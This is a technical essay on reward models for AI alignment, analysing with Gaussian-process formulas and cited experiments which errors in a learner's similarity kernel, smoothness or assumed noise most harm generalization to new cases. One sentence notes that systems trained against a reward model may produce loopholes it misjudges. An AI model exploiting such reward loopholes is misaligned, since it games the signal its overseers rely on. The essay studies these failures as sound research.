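# Which errors in a reward model's prior do most harm in new situations

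## Reward models, priors and similarity

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgments, that scores how good a case is, such as an action open to a robot or an answer drafted by a chatbot. People can judge only a small share of what such a system might do, so they score or compare some cases, an algorithm fits the model to their judgments, and the model scores the rest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots towards answers that people prefer, these scores are the training signal. Developers also use them to pick the best of several drafts.

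Most reward models for chatbots learn from comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, which uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Every answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, while an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the preferred answers tend to score higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model already trained on a great deal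 of text and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with a linear layer that outputs a single number.

Judgments alone constrain such a function only at the judged cases. One part of *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from this difficulty. Training data determine behaviour on a narrow range of inputs, and infinitely many functions match the data there but differ elsewhere. The function a system learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the preferences that come from the architecture, the optimiser, the order of the data and other design choices. AISI lists questions on which it knows of no earlier work, including when a learned reward model can be calibrated to a hidden true reward under "misspecified priors". A prior is what a learner assumes about the function before seeing any judgments, and a misspecified prior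 differs from the one that fits the true function, here human values.

The ambiguity appears in working systems. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each, using the same human preferences. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 drafts, two models from different pretraining runs chose different drafts more than half the time. Some of that could be near-ties among good drafts, but reward models from other pretraining runs also rated the chosen draft markedly lower than models from the picker's run did, even though all of them had learned from the same preference data.

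Reward models built on different base models disagree in recognisable ways. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same leanings in the base models, and the leanings persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Reward models that share a base model also disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models had the same base and training data, but the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged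 more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2 points. Harmless constant offsets between models could account for part of this, but the gaps between different answers' scores also varied substantially from model to model.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

Nobody can write down the prior of a large language model, but the prior of a Gaussian process (GP) consists of just two functions, a mean and a covariance. *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* lists this transparency among the method's attractions. One can change one part of the prior, keep the rest fixed, and calculate the effect on the predictions. How much of the result applies to a reward model built on a language model is a separate question, though certain infinitely wide neural networks do behave exactly like kernel methods.

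The more important of the two functions is the kernel. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* as a function k(x, x′) that takes two cases and returns their similarity. It must be symmetric, and for any cases x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of all the products cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) must not be negative. The second condition rules out incoherent sets of similarities, such as A almost identical to B, B almost identical to C, and A nothing like C. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−d²/γ²), where d is the distance between the two cases and γ sets the scale. It equals 1 for identical cases, 0.37 at distance γ and 0.02 at distance 2γ. Kernels also exist for texts, trees and graphs, so a kernel could compare descriptions of actions.

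A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of cases follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The prior mean m(x) gives the expected score of case x, and the kernel gives the covariances between scores. If two cases each have prior variance 1 and a similarity (covariance) of 0.8, then learning that the first scores one point above its mean raises the expected score of the second by 0.8.

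Now suppose that people have scored n cases, and that each recorded score yᵢ is the true value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². For a new case x the GP then has a prediction and a variance:

prediction = m(x) + k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

variance = k(x, x) − k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k∗

The prediction starts from the prior mean m(x). The vector y − m holds the surprises, which are the differences between the scores people gave the judged cases and the scores the prior mean gave them. K is the n × n table of training similarities, the kernel values among the judged cases. I is the identity matrix, so adding σ²I to K adds σ² to each case's similarity to itself. Multiplying the surprises by the inverse of K + σ²I turns them into weights. This makes two nearly identical judged cases count for little more than one, and it shrinks the weights when the assumed noise σ² is large. The vector k∗ lists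 the cross-similarities between the new case and each judged case, which determine how much each weight affects the prediction. If they are all zero, the prediction is m(x).

The posterior variance is the prior variance k(x, x) minus the part explained by the judged cases. The scores y do not appear in the formula, so when the kernel and noise level are fixed, the reported uncertainty depends on which cases people judged but not on the scores they gave.

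These formulas require numerical scores, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. With comparisons, the solution no longer has a closed form, but the kernel still carries information from judged cases to new ones. This role is easier to see in regression.

Kernel ridge regression gives the same prediction as a GP with a prior mean of zero, but without using probability. It finds the function f that minimises the average squared error on the judged cases plus a penalty, (σ²/n)‖f‖², where ‖f‖ is the size of f as measured by the kernel. Kanagawa and colleagues trace this equivalence back to 1970. Because the predictions are identical, theorems about one method's predictions also apply to the other's, and a reader who doubts that human values are a draw from a Gaussian distribution can treat the kernel as a rule for how heavily to penalise each function.

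The penalty ‖f‖² on a function depends on the kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues. The eigenfunctions are independent patterns φ₁, φ₂, …, and the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are their weights in the kernel, so that k(x, x′) = Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′). A pattern of amplitude a adds a²/λ to the penalty. Suppose the cases are points on a circular track. For a family of kernels that Kanagawa and colleagues work through, the patterns are a flat line and waves that complete one, two, three or more full cycles per lap. In the roughest kernel of the family, the waves have weights 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on; in the next smoothest, 1, 1/16, 1/81 and so on. The penalty for a three-cycle wave is therefore nine times that for a one-cycle wave of the same height under the first kernel, and 81 times under the second.

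Slow waves correspond to verdicts that change gradually from case to case, and fast waves to verdicts full of exceptions. When either kind could explain a handful of judgments, the learner will use slow waves. *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) describes this as a bias towards explaining data with simple functions, where the kernel's own weights determine which functions count as simple. The patterns and their weights also depend on how often each case occurs, so a different mix of cases changes them even when the kernel stays the same.

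### Two learners that agree on every judged case

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a robot assistant that steals candy and receives a penalty from its owner. The robot should learn to leave candy alone and to avoid other actions the owner would find harmful, without trying each of them first. Whether it does so depends on which actions it counts as similar to stealing candy.

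As an invented example, suppose people have scored "steal candy" −2 and "return a wallet" +2. The two actions have similarity 0.2, every case has similarity 1 to itself, the prior mean is zero and there is no noise. The matrix K then has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), and multiplying its inverse by the scores gives a weight of −2.5 to the candy and +2.5 to the wallet. The weights are larger than the scores because the two actions' scores are slightly positively correlated under the prior, but people gave them opposite scores.

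Suppose a new action, "take a coin from a shop", has a similarity of 0.8 to stealing candy and 0.1 to returning a wallet. The prediction is 0.8 × (−2.5) + 0.1 × 2.5 = −1.75, so the learner predicts that people will condemn taking the coin almost as strongly as they condemned stealing the candy.

A second learner has the two similarities reversed, 0.1 to the candy and 0.8 to the wallet. This could happen if it groups actions by the objects in them rather than by whether somebody takes what belongs to another, since coins and wallets both have to do with money. It predicts +1.75, rating a theft nearly as highly as returning lost property.

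Both learners fit the judged cases exactly. For a judged case, the list k∗ is a row of K, so multiplying it by the inverse of K and then by y returns the score that people gave. The two learners share the same K and the same y, so checking their predictions for the candy or the wallet can't tell them apart, and neither can comparing their error bars on the coin, which are equal. With these two judgments, the prediction for any new case is 2.5 times its similarity to the wallet minus 2.5 times its similarity to the candy. The 2.5 comes from the judgments, and everything else, including whether the score is positive or negative, comes from the prior.

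### The parts of a prior

The second learner is wrong only about its cross-similarities, the entries of k∗. A learner can also be wrong about the training similarities in K. Because K enters the formula through its inverse, an error there may do more or less harm than an error of the same size in k∗. Wynn and colleagues treat the two separately. They use the term "representational alignment" for the agreement between a learner's similarities and a person's, and measure it as the correlation between the two sets of similarity ratings over the same cases. This correlation pools all pairs of cases, so it doesn't distinguish errors in K from errors in k∗.

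Other mistakes concern the kernel's general shape. A learner may assume that values change more gradually, or more abruptly, between neighbouring cases than they do. This smoothness assumption is reflected in how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay. The assumed noise σ² also affects how smooth the learned function is, because a learner that assumes little noise has to bend its function to fit every stray judgment. The length scale (γ in the squared-exponential kernel) sets how far a judgment's influence extends, and the prior mean supplies the score for cases beyond that range. A very long length scale would extend the judgment on stealing candy to borrowing a pencil, while a very short one would hardly extend it to stealing chocolate.

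A kernel also has to compare actions by particular features, such as the sum of money involved, the owner's consent and the place where the action happens, and it can give most weight to one that people think irrelevant. If it gives no weight at all to the owner's consent, two actions that differ only in consent are equally similar to every other action. If they also have the same prior mean, they must receive the same score, whatever people say about either.

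For each of these parts, we need to find out how much harm a mistake does, whether more judgments correct it, and whether the part has to match human judgment for the learned values to carry over to new cases. The coin example suggests that a learner might do adequately with an assumption about smoothness that no person would recognise, and still fail badly because it wrongly treats one case as similar to another.

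A wrong prior over values is different from a wrong model of how people choose, which misdescribes how values show up in what people say and do. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* notes that rewards are never directly observable, so every method has to assume some such link. RLHF, for instance, assumes that labels reflect the true reward plus a particular kind of noise. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in this link affect a learner that infers rewards from people's actions. For any set of observed actions drawn from a continuous range, they constructed a human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model and whose most likely actions are exactly the observed ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half of the largest possible value. The construction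 alters behaviour at precisely the observed actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that if the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, the expected squared error is at most a constant times the average divergence between real and assumed behaviour. In their tests in grid mazes and a Lunar Lander game, with simulated biases and with a policy fitted to the play of ten people, the error likewise shrank as the model came closer to the human. These results don't settle what a wrong prior does, because Hong and colleagues fit rewards by maximum likelihood, with no prior, and assume that the data single out one reward, which removes the ambiguity that a prior exists to resolve. The σ² in the GP formulas strictly belongs to the model of how people choose, since it describes their judgments and not their values,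 but its effects are hard to separate from those of smoothness.

### Kinds of new situation

How much a faulty prior matters also depends on where new cases lie relative to the judged ones. Suppose people have judged thefts of sums between $1 and $100. Scoring a theft of $40 is interpolation, or prediction within the judged range, where judgments on both sides constrain the score. Scoring a theft of $10,000 is extrapolation, or prediction outside that range, where the learner can rely only on its assumptions about how the trend continues. The distinction is less clear when actions have many features, because an action can fall within the judged range on each feature but combine them in a way that no judged case does.

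Distribution shift concerns the mix of cases, not the position of any one of them. If a training set has 95 petty thefts for every 5 frauds and the ratio is reversed in use, the average error can rise steeply even when every new fraud lies well inside the judged range. The learner's mistakes about fraud hardly counted in training and now make up most of the total. A good test result on the training mix doesn't rule this out. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports such a failure in reward models built by training a strong language model on preference labels from a weaker one. These models could look successful on data like their training data and still fail to transfer to other preference datasets.

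RLHF itself shifts the kinds of answers a reward model has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model's generalization gap as the mismatch between how well it predicts preferences on the training mix and how well it predicts them on answers from the system trained against it. That system may produce styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare among the judged answers, and the reward model then has to extrapolate. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives this mismatch its own term in the error bound. Collecting more of the same kind of comparisons can improve the fit on the training mix, but it doesn't reduce the mismatch, which shrinks when people judge answers closer to those the trained system produces. Eisenstein and colleagues found that agreement between their reward models' rankings of the system's answers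 fell as RLHF went on, and that it was substantially lower between models from different pretraining runs.

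## Similarity between judged cases and new cases

Wynn and colleagues argue that an error in the similarities between judged and new cases (k∗) harms predictions more than an equal error in the similarities among judged cases (K). If so, anyone checking a reward model's similarities should concentrate on k∗. But the derivation relies on an assumption that rarely holds for human values. Without it, errors in K can do more harm, especially when people give opposite verdicts on two nearly identical cases. In experiments with human ratings, the accuracy of k∗ still predicted a learner's performance on new actions better than the accuracy of K did.

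### The argument for cross-similarities

Wynn and colleagues compare a student with its teacher, both Gaussian processes with a prior mean of zero and no noise. The two see the same scores but have different kernels. The harm from the student's kernel is the gap between their predictions for a new case. This gap equals the student's distance from the truth only if the teacher's similarities lead to the right scores.

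The errors grow as representational alignment falls. Suppose that the entries of both kernels are random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that the two sets of entries have correlation ρ. The gap between matching entries then has standard deviation s√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 0.45s when ρ is 0.9, s when ρ is 0.5 and 1.41s when ρ is zero, so the error at a correlation of 0.9 is already almost a third of the error at zero correlation. The formula gives only a rough sense of scale, because the coherence condition ties each similarity in a real kernel to the others, so the entries aren't independent.

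To see what such gaps do to predictions, take two judged cases with scores y₀ and y₁. Each has variance 1, and their similarity to each other is c. A new case has similarity c₀ to one and c₁ to the other. Wynn and colleagues then assume that the two cross-similarities are equal. If both are g, the prediction is

g(y₀ + y₁) / (1 + c)

A small error ε in g shifts this prediction by ε(y₀ + y₁)/(1 + c). The same error in c shifts it in the opposite direction by about g/(1 + c) times as much, which is a third as much when g and c are both 0.5. Coherence keeps g below 1 + c whenever c is above −0.5, so the error in k∗ does more harm unless the two judged cases have strongly opposed values under the prior.

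### What equal cross-similarities leave out

If c₀ and c₁ can differ, the prediction has two parts:

(c₀ + c₁)(y₀ + y₁) / 2(1 + c) + (c₀ − c₁)(y₀ − y₁) / 2(1 − c)

The part with the sums carries the combined verdict on the two judged cases into the prediction. The part with the differences, called the contrast, moves the prediction towards the verdict on whichever judged case the new one resembles more.

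When c₀ equals c₁, the contrast is zero and the learner can't favor one verdict over the other. In the coin example, where the two scores cancel, equal cross-similarities would give every new action a prediction of zero. The same happens whenever the prior mean is the average of the two scores, a common choice, because the surprises then sum to zero. Neither kind of error does any harm in that situation, so there is no harm to compare.

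Errors in K do most damage in the contrast, because its denominator contains 1 − c, which is tiny for near-duplicates. Suppose people score "borrow a neighbour's bicycle after asking" +1 and "borrow a neighbour's bicycle without asking" −1. The wording is almost the same, so the learner gives the pair a similarity of 0.95. A new action, "borrow a neighbour's ladder after asking", has similarity 0.8 to the approved action and 0.7 to the condemned one. The scores sum to zero, which leaves only the contrast, and the prediction is 0.1 × 2 / (2 × 0.05) = 2.0.

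Raising the similarity between the two judged actions by 0.025, to 0.975, doubles the prediction to 4.0. Raising the ladder's similarity to the approved action by the same amount moves the prediction only to 2.5. The error in K therefore shifts the prediction four times as much as the error in k∗, the reverse of the ranking that Wynn and colleagues derive.

For small errors and opposite scores, K matters more whenever c₀ − c₁ exceeds 1 − c. This can easily happen. At c = 0.95, the threshold 1 − c is 0.05, while coherence allows c₀ and c₁ to differ by up to 0.32. With a squared-exponential kernel, the threshold is about 0.01 for two judged cases a tenth of a length scale apart. If a new case lies on the same line, half a length scale beyond the nearer one, its similarities to the two cases differ by 0.08.

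However, a large shift in a score need not change what a system does. In the bicycle example, the error in K doubles the prediction for every new action. Their order and signs stay the same, so a system that picks the highest-scoring action would make the same choice. An error in one new action's cross-similarities changes only that action's score. For example, the ladder's score would turn negative if its similarity to the approved action fell below 0.7.

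Errors in K preserve the order here only because the scores cancel. Suppose the judged actions instead had scores of 1 and 0.8. At c = 0.95, a new action with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 to them gets a predicted score of 0.89, and one with similarities of 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.83. At c = 0.9, the predictions are 0.81 and 0.85, so the order reverses.

The usual measure of representational alignment, which Wynn and colleagues use, is Spearman's correlation. It compares only the order of the similarities, so it can miss these errors entirely. In the bicycle example, the error in K doubles the prediction but doesn't change the order, so the correlation between the similarities before and after the error is 1.

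### More than two judged cases

Wynn and colleagues extend their argument to n judged cases, all with the same similarity p to one another and the same similarity g to the new case. The formula they print can't be right. For two judged cases and one new one, it gives 2/(1 − p) times their own two-case result, which is four times too much at p = 0.5. The correct version follows from the fact that every row of K adds up to 1 + (n − 1)p:

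prediction = gΣy / (1 + (n − 1)p)

Comparing small changes in g and p shows that a shared error in the cross-similarities does more harm only if g is below p + 1/(n − 1). With two judged cases this limit is p + 1, which is why the two-case argument looks secure, but with 25 it is about p + 0.04. For large n, errors in K therefore do more harm whenever the new case resembles the judged cases more than they resemble one another, as a central case among scattered ones would.

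Suppose 25 judged cases all have a score of 1, the similarity between any two of them is p = 0.1, and the similarity of each to the new case is g = 0.2. The prediction for the new case is then 1.47. Adding 0.01 to g raises the prediction by 0.07, and adding 0.01 to p lowers it by 0.10. If the learner overestimates both by 0.01, the two effects mostly cancel and the prediction falls by 0.03.

These examples change all similarities of one kind together, but errors can also vary from pair to pair. The prediction is a weighted sum of the judged scores, with weights w = K⁻¹k∗, called kriging weights. These differ from the weights a = K⁻¹y, which multiply the similarities. An error ε in the similarity between the new case and judged case i shifts the prediction by εaᵢ. An error ε in the similarity between judged cases i and j shifts it by about −ε(wᵢaⱼ + wⱼaᵢ). Errors in K therefore affect the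 prediction only through the kriging weights, and have little effect when those weights are small. In the bicycle example the kriging weights are large, at 1.38 and −0.62.

If the errors for each pair are independent and of the same typical size, errors in K typically cause a smaller shift than errors in k∗ whenever the squared kriging weights sum to less than one half. In the example with 25 cases, they sum to 0.09, and independent errors in K do only about 0.4 times as much harm as those in k∗. But the shared error in K did more harm than the shared error in k∗, so which part matters more depends on whether the errors have a common direction. Random noise in similarity ratings would mostly average out over the training pairs, but consistently overrating all pairs with similar wording would not.

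*Gaussian Process Prediction under Gaussian Input Error* (Rahman and Taskin, 2026) studies a related problem, prediction from cases whose recorded positions are slightly wrong, such as animals tracked by GPS. Position errors change both K and k∗. The paper's theorem gives their first-order effect on the mean squared error, in which each change in k∗ is multiplied by one kriging weight and each change in K by the product of two. The learner adjusts for the typical size of the position errors, so its prior isn't wrong, but the influence of K again depends on large weights.

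### How assumed noise changes the comparison

Assuming noise in the judgments reduces how much near-duplicates amplify errors in the prior. With noise variance σ², the denominators 1 + c and 1 − c become 1 + σ² + c and 1 + σ² − c. In the bicycle example, a noise variance of 0.1 lowers the prediction from 2.0 to 0.67. The error in K now shifts the prediction by 0.13 instead of 2.0, and the error in k∗ shifts it by 0.17 instead of 0.5, so the error in k∗ again does more harm. With n equally similar judged cases, the limit on g rises to p + (1 + σ²)/(n − 1).

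A general bound shows the same pattern. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (Sutherland and Schneider, 2015) studies a method that replaces a kernel with an approximation that is faster to compute, which introduces small errors into both K and k∗. It extends a bound from *On the Impact of Kernel Approximation on Learning Accuracy* (Cortes, Mohri and Talwalkar, 2010), which allowed for errors in K but treated k∗ as exact. In the extended bound for kernel ridge regression, the term for errors in k∗ is proportional to 1/σ² and the term for errors in K to 1/σ⁴, so doubling the assumed noise variance σ² halves the first term and quarters the second.

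The bound limits the worst case and doesn't describe typical harm. If no similarity is wrong by more than ε, and no similarity exceeds 1, the term for K is n/σ² times the term for k∗. With 25 judgments and a noise variance of 1, it is 25 times as large. Worst-case analysis therefore doesn't support a general rule that errors in k∗ do more harm than errors in K, although such a rule could hold on average for the kernels and cases used in practice.

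### Simulated learners

Wynn and colleagues began their experiments with a simulated bandit task, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees the reward for that action only. Each of 50 actions had a morality score between −3 and 3. At every step the learner chose one of ten randomly selected actions and received its score plus noise as the reward. The learner used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward for each action from the learner's current beliefs and picks the action with the highest draw. A run ended once the learner had picked the best available action five times in a row.

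Wynn and colleagues gave the best-aligned learner a similarity matrix computed from the true scores. For the other learners, they gave up to 50 of the actions new random scores and recomputed the similarities. Across more than 2,300 runs, learners with more accurate similarities earned more reward and took fewer immoral actions. The correlation between alignment and mean reward was 0.65 for Gaussian process regression, 0.71 for kernel regression and 0.75 for support vector regression, another kernel method. The correlations between alignment and the number of immoral actions were −0.70, −0.75 and −0.80, respectively. Below a certain level of alignment, the kernel learners did worse than a baseline that used no similarities and learned about each action separately.

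These runs show that corrupted similarities slow learning, but they can't separate the effects of errors in K from those of errors in k∗, because giving an action a false score changes its similarity to every other action, tried or untried. The uncorrupted kernel is also computed from the scores that the learner has to discover, so it is a more direct guide to those scores than people's similarity judgments are to their values.

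### Learning from human ratings

To test with real judgments, Wynn and colleagues adapted 50 actions from the Justice category of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Ask the police officer for directions to get home". Twenty people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on each of ten values, including morality, honesty and loyalty, and the average rating served as the reward. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions in each pair were, and each of the 1,225 pairs received more than 20 ratings.

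The learners' kernels came from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers. The distance between two lists indicates how similar the texts are. The other four were GPT chat models that rated how related two actions were. Agreement with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 had the highest.

Each learner practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps with feedback, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Wynn and colleagues ran this 100 times for each kernel and measured alignment separately over the 300 pairs of practice actions, the 625 pairs that join a practice action to a new one, and all 1,225 pairs. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the mean reward on new actions.

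| Value | Training similarities | Cross-similarities | All similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.497 | 0.770 | 0.631 |
| Integrity | 0.526 | 0.771 | 0.610 |
| Loyalty | 0.446 | 0.747 | 0.598 |
| Social status | 0.418 | 0.732 | 0.550 |
| Compassion | 0.537 | 0.691 | 0.533 |
| Popularity | 0.403 | 0.623 | 0.453 |
| Honesty | 0.347 | 0.601 | 0.405 |
| Fairness | 0.345 | 0.573 | 0.353 |
| Enjoyability | 0.274 | 0.496 | 0.225 |
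| Difficulty | −0.475 | −0.063 | −0.241 |

For nine of the ten values, alignment on the cross-similarities correlated more strongly with higher rewards than alignment on the training similarities did. The difference between the two correlations ranged from 0.15 for compassion to 0.31 for social status. Alignment on the cross-similarities also correlated more strongly with taking fewer bad actions, defined as those rated below 50. For morality, the correlation with the number of bad actions was −0.77 for cross-similarities and −0.49 for training similarities.

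Difficulty is the exception. Kernels with more human-like cross-similarities did no better at finding difficult actions, and those with more human-like training similarities did worse (a correlation of −0.475). Wynn and colleagues treat the effect as statistically insignificant and suggest that difficulty depends too much on the individual for a shared similarity structure to capture it. That may explain why human-like similarities didn't help, but chance is not an obvious explanation for the worse results, because the correlation is larger in magnitude than several that they count as significant. People may also judge two actions alike for reasons that have little to do with how hard the actions are.

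### How much the correlations can bear

The larger number of pairs does not seem to explain why cross-similarities came out ahead. Although 625 pairs give a steadier measure of a kernel's general quality than 300 do, all 1,225 pairs should then give the best measure, and they predicted reward less well than the cross-similarities alone for each of the nine values.

During the practice phase, the learner chose only among practice actions, so its predictions never used the cross-similarities to the other 25 actions. Yet alignment on the cross-similarities correlated with practice rewards about as well as alignment on the training similarities did (0.45 and 0.38, respectively, for morality). Some of the correlation must therefore come from something other than the use of cross-similarities in prediction. Kernels that are good in one block of pairs may also be good in others. The random division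 of the actions, which changed between runs, may also have affected both alignment and reward.

Twenty kernels is also a small sample, and none of them came close to human similarities. Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for correlations as weak as 0.13, which is impossible with 20 data points. They evidently counted each run separately, although a hundred runs with one kernel add little evidence about other kernels. A higher correlation for cross-similarities also doesn't show that errors in them do more harm than equal errors in training similarities. If the 20 kernels differed more in their cross-similarities than in their training similarities, the cross-similarities could predict reward better even if both kinds of error were equally harmful.

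Wynn and colleagues gradually mixed the human similarity matrix into the language models' kernels, and every model improved on every measure. This is better evidence than a correlation that human-like similarities cause better learning, though the mixing corrected K and k∗ together. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from inside larger models. Training one model's internal similarities towards human moral judgments cut the success rate of attacks on a safety benchmark from 26.2% to 14.7%, and training on shuffled judgments achieved only about a fifth of that reduction.

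Wynn and colleagues also checked whether human similarities help with any task. They built a kernel that compared actions by the length of their descriptions, and a reward that depended only on length. On morality, the human kernel earned a mean reward of 71.3 on new actions and made 18 bad choices, while the length kernel earned 51.6 and made 438. With the length reward, the length kernel earned more during practice (80.4 against 70.2), but the human kernel earned slightly more on new actions (48.3 against 44.3). Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few divisions of the actions on which the length kernel did very badly. The control therefore works well for practice but less well for generalization, where the comparison between K and k∗ matters most.

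The human kernel also outperformed the length kernel on difficulty, by 66.2 to 42.6 on new actions. Human similarities evidently carry some information about difficulty, although the language-model kernels closest to them did not benefit from it.

Wynn and colleagues had nine chat models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, choose actions directly after reading a list of earlier actions and rewards. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, presumably because their training had already taught them which actions people approve of. Alignment correlated with reward at only 0.1, and with immoral choices at −0.16. Because nearly every model performed almost perfectly, these correlations can't show how much similarity matters for values that a model has yet to learn.

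Larger and more recent experiments avoid that ceiling by measuring how training on one value changes behaviour on others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on 49 values, one value at a time, and tested each resulting model on 66 values in scenarios where two values conflict. Similarity between the written descriptions of the trained value and another value hardly predicted the change in behaviour on the other value (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the two values predicted the change better (correlation 0.45). Because each model learned a single value, the experiment tests similarities between learned and unlearned values, the counterpart of k∗, but doesn't test K. It also shows that a model can represent two values differently even when their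 descriptions are similar, so a check of cross-similarities has to use the similarities that the learner relies on.

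## Smoothness and assumed noise

A single wrong assumption about smoothness can cause all the errors in K and k∗. This mistake usually slows learning without stopping it, and a suitable choice of the assumed noise σ² removes most of the delay. Both findings depend on having judged cases close to the new one.

### Three degrees of smoothness

A kernel's shape at very short distances determines how rough the functions drawn from the prior are. Suppose two cases lie a distance d = ℓ/100 apart, where ℓ is the length scale, and every value has a prior standard deviation of 1. The two values typically differ by 0.14 under the exponential kernel, exp(−d/ℓ), and by 0.01 under the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²). Functions drawn from the exponential kernel are jagged and have no well-defined slope, while those drawn from the squared-exponential kernel can be differentiated any number of times.

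The Matérn family covers the range in between, with a parameter that sets how many times its functions can be differentiated. It includes the exponential kernel and (1 + d/ℓ)exp(−d/ℓ); the latter's functions can be differentiated once. As the parameter grows, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel.

The eigenvalues show the same ordering. On the circular track, the exponential kernel's weights for fast waves fall as 1/q², where q is the number of cycles per lap. The table compares the three kernels on a track ten length scales long. Its last column gives the penalty for a ten-cycle wave relative to a one-cycle wave of the same height.

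| Kernel | Weight of fast waves | Relative penalty at ten cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | falls as 1/q² | 29 |
| Once-differentiable Matérn | falls as 1/q⁴ | 840 |
| Squared-exponential | falls faster than any power of q | 300 million |

A single number m, the kernel's smoothness, can summarise this decay. In one dimension, the weights fall as 1/q²ᵐ. The exponential kernel has m = 1, the once-differentiable Matérn kernel has m = 2, and no finite m describes the squared-exponential kernel.

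### Which patterns the learner fits

Suppose people have scored n cases spread evenly around the track, with some noise in their judgments. For each wave, the learner multiplies the height estimated from the scores by nλ/(nλ + σ²), where λ is the wave's weight in the kernel. It fits a wave almost fully when nλ is far above σ² and shrinks it almost to zero when nλ is far below. Ignoring constant factors, the change from fitting to shrinking happens at (n/σ²)^(1/(2m)) cycles per lap. With 10,000 judgments and σ² = 1, the learner fits about 100 waves if m = 1, about 10 if m = 2, and about 3 if m = 4.

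Fitting more waves lets more of the judges' noise into the predictions but leaves out less of the truth. If the learner fits Q waves and the true smoothness is m₀, the squared error from noise is about Q/n and the squared error from ignored waves is about Q^(−(2m₀−1)). The two balance when Q is n^(1/(2m₀)), which is 10 in this example if m₀ = 2. Compared with a learner that fits 10 waves, the one that fits 100 has ten times the squared error from noise, and the one that fits 3 has about thirty times the squared error from ignored waves.

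The best cut-off depends on the truth and the number of judgments, but not on the kernel. A learner with the wrong kernel can therefore reach it by changing σ², which must scale as n^(1−m/m₀). With 10,000 judgments, the learner with m = 1 reaches the best cut-off of 10 waves when σ² is 100, and the learner with m = 4 reaches it when σ² is 0.0001.

The best σ² can therefore be far from the actual noise in people's judgments, even if developers know that noise exactly. The assumed noise σ² scales the penalty in kernel ridge regression, so it acts as regularization. It controls how closely the learner follows the data and can make up for a kernel that is too rough or too smooth.

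### How much data a wrong smoothness costs

Wang and Jing (2022), in *Gaussian process regression*, prove how fast a mismatched learner improves when the truth is itself a draw from a Gaussian process of smoothness m₀ over a d-dimensional region. If both kernels are Matérn, m is at least m₀, and σ² varies as n^(1−m/m₀), the typical error falls as

n^(−(m₀−d/2)/(2m₀)),

which is the rate for the correct kernel. If m is below m₀ and σ² stays fixed, the error falls at least as fast as

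n^(−(m−d/2)/(2m)).

When d = 1 and m₀ = 2, the exponent with matched smoothness is 0.375, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 460 times as many judgments. With m = 1 the exponent is 0.25, and the same improvement takes 10,000 times as many.

Tuning σ² can also avoid that extra error. Wang and Jing show that when the true function is fixed rather than drawn at random, a tuned learner keeps the matched rate as long as m is at least half the function's smoothness. For some functions, the rate has an extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. Draws from the process in the example have a smoothness of 1.5 as functions, so a kernel with m = 1 qualifies.

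Wang and Jing's bound stops improving once the function is more than twice as smooth as the kernel. An exponential kernel learning a function of smoothness 4 would need about 320 times the data to cut error tenfold, while the best possible method needs about 180 times. *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) reports the same effect, called saturation, for kernels over many features.

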